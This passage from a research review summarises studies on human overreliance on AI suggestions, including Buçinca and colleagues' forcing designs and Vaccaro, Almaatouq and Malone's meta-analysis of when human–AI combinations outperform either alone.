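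Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence score. Others had to answer before seeing them, click a button to see them, or wait 30 seconds. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove. It combines the last three designs, which did not differ significantly, so it doesn't show the effect of answering first on its own.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Answer first, click or wait |
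|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The three designs reduced overreliance, but people using them still did much worse than people without an AI when the AI was wrong. Average accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people lost some of the benefit of correct suggestions. By the accuracy formula, they were right on about 67% of the meals that the AI judged correctly, compared with 72% when they saw the suggestion immediately. If these rates held, showing the suggestion immediately would give higher average accuracy once the AI was right more than about 79% of the time. The five-point loss is an estimate, though, and could be due to chance.

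Buçinca and colleagues also report that people liked the safer designs less. Their evidence for this trade-off is mainly correlational, in that people who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when its suggestion was wrong. People rated the safer designs as significantly more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64, but they didn't find the task more difficult. The differences in trust and in wanting to use the system again were not significant.

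The three designs also helped some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues asked participants how much they enjoyed demanding thinking. When the AI was wrong, those who enjoyed it chose both the right ingredient to replace and the best replacement 11% of the time with the designs, compared with 2% without them. For the other participants, the rise from 3% to 6% was not statistically significant.

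If fact-checkers had to answer before seeing the AI's explanation, they would have to look for evidence themselves, which would use up much of the time the explanation saves. Answering first also doesn't reliably protect people from being misled by a language model. In the Covid-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people who had answered first still often switched from a right answer to a wrong one after talking to a single adviser. In the study by Gor and colleagues, trivia players also answered first, but wrong suggestions rarely misled them. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer from the start, so it isn't clear how much answering first helped.

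### When people and AI beat the better of the two

People's own ability may matter more than the design of the aid. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations to compare experiments with different scoring systems.

People using AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. When people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

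Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. The AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI.

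This supports sending people only the claims on which they are likely to do better than the AI, as Jain and colleagues did. But the choice of aid still matters for those claims, because quotations helped Google's raters with them and the displays with a verdict did not.

Across the 106 experiments, adding an explanation or a confidence score made no significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to both. Fok and Weld's account allows another interpretation, because if most of the explanations didn't let people verify the answer, their average effect is little evidence about those that do. The experiments also varied greatly, and most predate widespread research on chatbots, so the average is a poor basis for predicting how well quotations from a current language model would work.

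In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned some parts of the task to people and others to the AI in advance. These combinations did better than either alone by 0.22 standard deviations on average, but with so few results the true effect could be negative. Xu and colleagues' method of splitting factual questions between people and the AI is a later example of this division.
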